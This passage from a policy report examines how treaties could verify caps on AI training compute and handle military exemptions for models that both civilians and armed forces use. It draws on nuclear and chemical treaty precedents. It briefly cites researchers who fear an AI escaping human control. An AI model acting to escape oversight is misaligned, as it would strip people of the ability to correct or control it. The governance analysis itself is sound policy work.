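*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. It proposes six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people, for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The table adds two methods from Scher and Thiergart, chip counts and bandwidth limits.

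| Method | What it could show about a run's size | Does it expose the model? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | The most computing a site could do | No | Possible now, with access to the site |
| Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips | That the chips can't easily join in one large run | No | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Security features in chips | What the chips actually did | Not if the chips are secure | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain |
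| Taps on the network between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Not if the analysis stays sealed | Inspectors need suitable taps and trusted computers |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the expected total | Only to a trusted computer that repeats samples | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | That somebody hid a run | Depends on what staff may report | Nearly ready, effect uncertain |
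| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the developer's account | Depends on the questions | Precedents exist, effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Hidden chips or data centers | Possibly, if spies get far enough | In use for other treaties, effect uncertain |

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as states let them in, but the count gives only an upper limit on a run's size. Nobody has finished building the methods that could measure the actual size without exposing the model. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, yet they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They think most of the other methods they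 reviewed need years of work.

Bandwidth limits may be the most useful compromise for a model with military users. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing code or prompts. But a developer couldn't switch those chips back to large training runs when user demand fell.

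Defense work probably makes whistleblowing less reliable. An engineer with a security clearance who reports a hidden run may be disclosing classified information, which is a crime in many countries. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments and suggest narrow programs in which staff report privately. A state would have to agree in advance that such reports are lawful.

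Scher and Thiergart describe running safety tests in sealed areas inside a chip that run only code both sides have approved. An inspector could test a model there without seeing its weights, and the developer wouldn't see the test. Simple versions should be available soon, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Sealing the test also doesn't help if the state wants to hide the result.

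### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a way to let inspectors into a sensitive site without showing them everything. Chemical plants posed a similar problem because the same equipment can make pesticides or weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had few military uses while the chemical industry was widespread, so the strongest pressure to limit inspections came from companies protecting trade secrets. States agreed to an intrusive inspection system despite that pressure.

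Under the convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another. The inspected state then has a right to "managed access", which lets it remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipe from a sample, and it may ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it doesn't give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

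Much of this would work in a data center. The operator could turn off the screens and let inspectors choose racks at random to count. Inspectors might measure the power supply and outside connections of a hall that serves a classified network without entering it. A sealed computer could replace the full register and report only whether the total was below the cap.

Chemicals leave traces that a laboratory can find weeks later, but a chip keeps no lasting record of its calculations, so inspectors would have to install their instruments before the run. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a limited precedent. No state demanded a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so managed access has had little testing in the hostile situation for which negotiators designed it.

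### Chips outside the count

Secrecy largely prevents inspectors from verifying compliance with safety duties, at least for now. They can test the commercial Model A like any customer, but for the government version they would mostly have to rely on the state's assurances.

The case for counting chips is stronger when inspectors want to check the size of a training run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Data center locations are hardly more secret, and many are visible by satellite. Chip counts are more sensitive, but states have also declared how many missiles they have.

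The count works only if it includes the chips that do secret work. Suppose the 100,000-chip site reserves a fifth of its capacity for the armed forces, and the treaty lets the state keep that part off the register. The reserved chips provide 43 million chip-hours every 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about five and a half months. Inspectors could account for all of the other 80,000 chips and still not know whether the company had trained an oversized civilian model in the closed part of the building. The company could move such a model's weights out of the closed part as a file.

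Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake. Baker writes that their early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker found no known major failures under the strongest versions of verification, though few states are known to have attempted serious violations.

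Governments may be less willing to accept this much intrusion for AI, because they have so far treated it as less urgent than nuclear weapons. Baker advises starting with a limited system that can grow. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their missiles, in 1972, they checked compliance without inspections. They didn't agree to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites until 15 years later.

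## How could a treaty keep its military exemption from undoing its civilian rules?

Negotiators who want to exempt armed forces can attach the exemption to an activity, a use, a model or a single copy of a model. The table gives six possible clauses for an imaginary treaty that caps civilian training runs at 10^26 operations and requires developers to test their models and report serious accidents. Model A took 5×10^26 operations to train, which is over the cap, and Model B took 9.95×10^25, just under it. Each developer sells its model to both the public and the armed forces.

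| Clause | Model wording | Model A's training run | The armed forces' copy of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt whatever a state calls military | "This Treaty does not apply to activities that a Party considers military." | Legal, if the state calls it military | Exempt |
| Exempt military use only | "The cap applies to every training run. No other rule applies to use by armed forces." | Illegal | Exempt from testing and reporting, but not from the cap |
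| Exempt military-only models | "The cap does not apply to a model that only armed forces order and use." | Illegal, because civilians will use the model | Under civilian rules |
| Withdrawal by notice | "A Party may withdraw a declared copy of a lawful model from the rules on deployment, on agreed conditions." | Illegal | Exempt after notice |
| No exemption | "This Treaty applies equally to armed forces." | Illegal | Under the same rules as any other copy |
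| Separate models | "Armed forces may not use a model that shares a training run with a civilian one." | Illegal for a civilian product | Forbidden |

### Exempt whatever a state calls military

The best argument for a blanket exemption is that states would sign a treaty that had one. No government would have to show anyone a defense contract or let inspectors near a base. The treaty would still bind developers without defense customers, and negotiators could tighten it later. A stricter treaty that the United States and China refused to join would hardly limit frontier training.

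But most of the leading American developers already supply the armed forces, so their government could exempt every large training run with a letter. Other countries might never find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left defense out of its counts because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules, and a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. The other parties to the treaty would likewise be unable to tell whether a state had exempted all of its training runs or none.

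Negotiators could require a state to announce each exemption it claims and the size of the training run it covers. Other parties could then see how much training was exempt, though this wouldn't stop the state from claiming the exemption again.

### Exempt military use but cap all training

Under this clause, armed forces can use a lawful model however they like, but nobody may train a model above the cap. An inspector therefore doesn't have to ask who ordered a training run or why.

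The United States and the Soviet Union once had to keep a civilian exemption from undoing a military limit. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps. The treaty exempted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Weapons designers could have learned from those too, so in 1976 the two countries signed a second treaty that set the same 150-kiloton limit for each peaceful explosion.

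Covering military runs would also require few new inspection methods. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work of verifying any rule, including limits on military AI, is establishing which models, data and code a data center used. The clause would mainly add sites to inspect, some of them very sensitive.

Its main weakness is that no army could have a model above the cap, even if a country outside the treaty was building one. The rule would also prevent a military version of Model B, since training it for another 1×10^24 operations would push it over the cap. Negotiators could allow an extra 2 per cent, or 2×10^24 operations, for copies that stay with the armed forces. That allowance is far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but the computation used in post-training keeps growing, so defense ministries would soon ask for more.

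The clause also leaves military use unregulated. That may be acceptable in a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating certain models, but it would be a poor way to limit autonomous weapons.

### Exempt models that only armed forces use

This clause, like the word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act, makes a developer choose between civilian and military customers, and few companies would give up the civilian market to escape the cap. A defense ministry could still commission a large model of its own, which makes the clause easier for armed forces to accept than a cap on everyone.

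Trager and colleagues' proposal to govern civilian AI separately comes close to this, at least under their formal definition, which counts Model A as civilian. They would enforce the rules through trade. An international organisation would certify countries, and certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. If a government let Model A's developer break the cap, the country could lose its certification, and its companies could lose foreign customers for anything built with AI. That would put pressure on the developer of a shared model by threatening the commercial sales that bring in most of the model's revenue, but it would put much less pressure on the developer of a model that only an army uses.

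Such a model could be as large as the state could afford. Trager and colleagues warn that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between companies, and that states behind the leaders may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. They want governments to pursue military rules in parallel with civilian ones. They start with civilian AI partly because companies lead the field, but a military-only exemption could weaken that reason. If states could train larger models than companies could, some of the most advanced work would probably move into state projects.

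A state that limits the exemption to "only armed forces" is also making a promise about the future. Negotiators could make that promise harder to break by borrowing a rule from nuclear exporters. A United Nations (2000) conference paper describes the supply conditions of the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states. For some importers, the ban on making weapons covers both the nuclear material they buy and any material they produce, process or use in the facility that receives the exporter's equipment.

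A treaty could restrict everything a developer makes from an exempt military model, including fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on its answers. Inspectors might be able to trace these models through training records, but it would be much harder to prove that the exempt model had helped write the code for the company's next civilian product.

### Let a state withdraw a model by notice

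People who draft AI treaties often borrow from nuclear agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, takes some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear rule closest to the problem of shared models covers submarine fuel and is rarely discussed.

Baker explains that all but ten states have committed under nonproliferation treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. The states that made this commitment declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans only nuclear explosives, so it doesn't cover other military uses of uranium, such as fueling submarine reactors, and no navy wants foreign inspectors aboard its submarines.

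The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets conditions for a military exemption in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, its template for inspection agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The state must tell the agency that it wants to remove nuclear material from inspection for a military activity that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. It must also confirm that it hasn't promised to use that particular material only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't make nuclear explosives with it. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances inspections will stop. The agency must know the total amount and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

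The agency has to agree to these procedures, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. VCDNP (2023), a research center in Vienna, notes that the agency's director general originally proposed requiring approval from its Board of Governors.

The extent of the IAEA's say matters again now that Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. No state had completed a paragraph 14 arrangement when Australia began to discuss one. A circular the IAEA distributed in 2025 sets out critics' objections to transferring a large amount of weapon-grade uranium outside inspection, and their doubts about how to interpret the clause. States still disagree about what the clause means half a century after negotiators wrote it, so an AI treaty should settle in advance who has to approve a withdrawal from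 inspection.

An AI version might require the state to identify the copy by its fingerprint sixty days before deployment and declare its training compute and the network where it will run. The state would also list the duties it wants to suspend, set an end date, and report each year how many copies it has withdrawn. Before anyone could offer a copy to civilians, the developer would have to meet all the civilian rules.

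For example, the state could withdraw the armed forces' copy of Model B from accident reporting while the public version stayed under the rules. It could not withdraw Model A's training run, because the clause covers only lawful models that already exist. If the clause covered training runs too, it would differ from a blanket exemption only in requiring more paperwork.

The strongest argument for this clause is that it lets other states see how many exempt models there are and how large they are, without revealing how the military uses them. Each exemption also covers only one copy of a model and has an end date, so a defense contract can't remove a whole family of models from the treaty unnoticed.

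The comparison with uranium fails because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. If a navy takes 100 kilograms of uranium for a submarine, inspectors who weigh the civilian stock will find it 100 kilograms lighter. But an army can copy Model B onto a classified network and leave the civilian copy unchanged. The army can also claim to return the model by deleting one copy while keeping another. Inspectors can use a fingerprint to confirm that two files contain the same model, but not to find out how many such files exist.

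Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on the state's honesty. That would be reckless for the training cap, but it is tolerable for duties such as accident reporting, where one undeclared copy of a lawful model does limited harm.

Powerful states might also demand easier terms. According to the preamble to the UK's IAEA agreement (UK government, 2018), states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all material in their peaceful activities. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, accepts inspections of its civil material but can exclude some for national security reasons. The United States and China, whose large training runs matter most, could ask for a similar privilege.

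### No exemption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, applies the same training limits to companies and armies, so it doesn't need to classify a shared model as civilian or military.

The draft lets people go on running existing AI, so armed forces could still use a government version delivered before the agreement, though no one could retrain it with more than 10^23 operations. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and suggest relying more on automated instruments there and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. They admit that other states may find this special treatment unfair.

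The agreement's technical body could also permit larger runs for activities it considers safe. A defense ministry could apply, but the United States and China would each have a veto, so neither could easily get a large military model approved over the other's objection.

The case for no exemption is strongest if the danger lies in the model itself. Scher and colleagues fear an AI that escapes human control, and it would matter little whether an army or a company built it. Their draft also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computing a developer needs. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Model A within the imaginary cap of 10^26 operations after about a year and a half. A military exemption for research could therefore undermine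 a cap even if armed forces never trained a model above it, because their methods might leak or spread when researchers change jobs.

States have accepted direct limits on their armed forces before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. But battleships are hard to hide, and a rival could count the remaining ones without learning how to build them.

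The draft by Scher and colleagues would require much more access. For any run above 10^22 operations, the state would have to hand over the finished model if the technical body asked for it. Other states wouldn't get the model, but the body would pass declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to both the United States and China. Each of those two countries would have to accept that the other knew about all of its significant military training runs.

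Leaving would be hard too. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, surrender or disable every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. It couldn't join, learn how the inspections worked and then leave with its data centers intact. A government that thought it might need a larger military model would have a strong reason never to join.

Scher and colleagues describe stages meant to make such an agreement easier to reach, beginning with voluntary transparency. Early on, the United States and China would privately tell each other once a year what their most consequential AI systems were for and where their data centers were, without sharing weights or algorithms. That seems a more realistic first request of armed forces than inspection.

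### Require separate models

A treaty could also forbid armed forces from sharing models with civilians. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the best-known case for separation. The paper is about national security rather than treaties, and concludes that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models.

One of their reasons is that an adversary can study a commercial model and use what it learns to attack a military model built from it. The adversary doesn't need the weights for this, since some attacks can recover training data or imitate a model using only its answers.

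Their other main reason is personal data. Commercial models learn from large amounts of information about private individuals, and Khlaaf and colleagues fear that this data could help armed forces conduct surveillance and select targets. Foreign armies could gain the same ability, since they can use the same commercial models. Khlaaf and colleagues think governments should consider removing personal data from training sets.

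They are skeptical of limits on training compute. In 2024 they objected that almost no existing model exceeded 10^26 operations, but xAI has since used about five times that much for Grok 4, so the objection is out of date. They also argued that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less compute, which is still a good reason to lower any cap over time. Using their separation rule to protect a compute cap would apply it to a purpose they didn't intend.

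Many nuclear suppliers already keep civilian and military uses somewhat separate by selling uranium, or the technology to enrich it, only to buyers who promise to use the product peacefully. VCDNP (2022) defines diversion as committing to use material peacefully and then using it for something else. Some promises are stricter. The IAEA (2026) describes an older inspection system under which it must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose", which would rule out submarines as well as bombs.

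Governments keep accounts of which promises apply to which uranium. The United States makes tritium for its warheads in a commercial power reactor in Tennessee, and has to fuel it with uranium that is not under a peaceful-use promise. The reactor serves both civilian and military purposes, and the fuel accounts separate the two. Owners can swap promises between two equal batches of uranium, because the total amount under each promise stays the same.

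Those accounts work because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place. A developer can supply the same weights to a million civilian users and an army without changing any quantity in the accounts. A separation rule for AI would therefore have to apply from the training run onward and require the army to have its own base model. Even then, the two models might be built with the same data, methods and engineers.

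Requiring separate models for military use would be expensive. A defense ministry would have to pay for a second frontier training run or settle for a weaker model, and staff who use GenAI.mil for office work would have to stop or wait for a military replacement. A rule that applied only to targeting and similar systems would be much cheaper, and the security argument for separation is strongest for those systems.

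Full separation also stops armed forces from using civilian models, even though that does the cap no harm. Nuclear suppliers mainly want to keep civilian uranium out of weapons programs, and they welcome transfers from military to civilian use. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power plants. With a training cap, military-to-civilian transfers are the dangerous ones. An army that buys Model B gets a model anyone may lawfully train, but a civilian who buys an exempt military model gets one that no company could lawfully have trained for the civilian market. A one-way rule would let armed forces use civilian models but keep exempt military models, and anything made from them, out of the civilian market. It would protect the cap and cost much less than building two separate base models.

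### Limit only military AI

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest the reverse of a military exemption, which is to limit compute only for military AI. They argue that general limits are controversial because they could harm innovation, privacy and competition, whereas a military limit would leave beneficial civilian work alone.

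The difficulty is the definition of military AI, which includes any system that armed forces have "developed, operated, or utilized". Suppose a treaty capped such systems at 10^26 operations. A developer could freely train Model A above that cap and sell it to banks, but the armed forces could not use it. A government would probably refuse to give its soldiers a weaker model than the one anybody can buy online. An army's secret use of Model A would also be hard to detect, since the weights would already be on the market.

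If the treaty covered only models that armed forces develop themselves, they would buy commercial ones instead. Closing that gap would mean limiting commercial training too, which the proposal tries to avoid. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that civilian and military AI are technically difficult to tell apart, and compare this problem with the long failure to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

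The proposal also rests on the hypothesis that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and it calls for researchers to test this. If the hypothesis is right, a military limit on computing power could work for systems that defense contractors build from scratch for one task, such as planning strikes or controlling drones, but it wouldn't do much about a chatbot that much of the economy also uses.

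### One rule for training, another for deployment

Negotiators don't have to pick a single clause. The training cap needs a rule that inspectors can apply before anyone has used the model, while the rules on deployment can depend on who uses it. A combined text might read:

> The training cap applies to every training run, whoever orders it. After giving notice, a Party may exempt a declared copy of a lawful model from specified deployment rules while only its armed forces use that copy. That copy may receive up to 2×10^24 operations of training beyond the cap. Nobody may supply it, or any model made from it, to civilians until it meets all civilian rules.

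Model A's training run would be illegal, whatever its developer had promised the armed forces. Model B's developer could give the army's copy its extra 1×10^24 operations, and the state could then exempt that copy from testing or accident reporting. If the extra training also proved useful to businesses, the developer couldn't sell them the military version, because it would be slightly over the civilian cap. The developer would have to reproduce the improvement in a version within the cap.

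If the army made an undeclared second copy of a model, the state would be in breach of the treaty, but the model itself would still be lawful or nearly so. The rule on declaring copies would depend most on trust, but breaking it would do the least damage.

Armed forces would have to let inspectors count their chips and forgo models far above the cap. Some governments will refuse. The next best treaty text would exempt military-only runs, require states to declare the size of each run before it starts, and add the one-way rule. Other states would then know how large a model each army was training, though they would have to trust it not to let the weights out.
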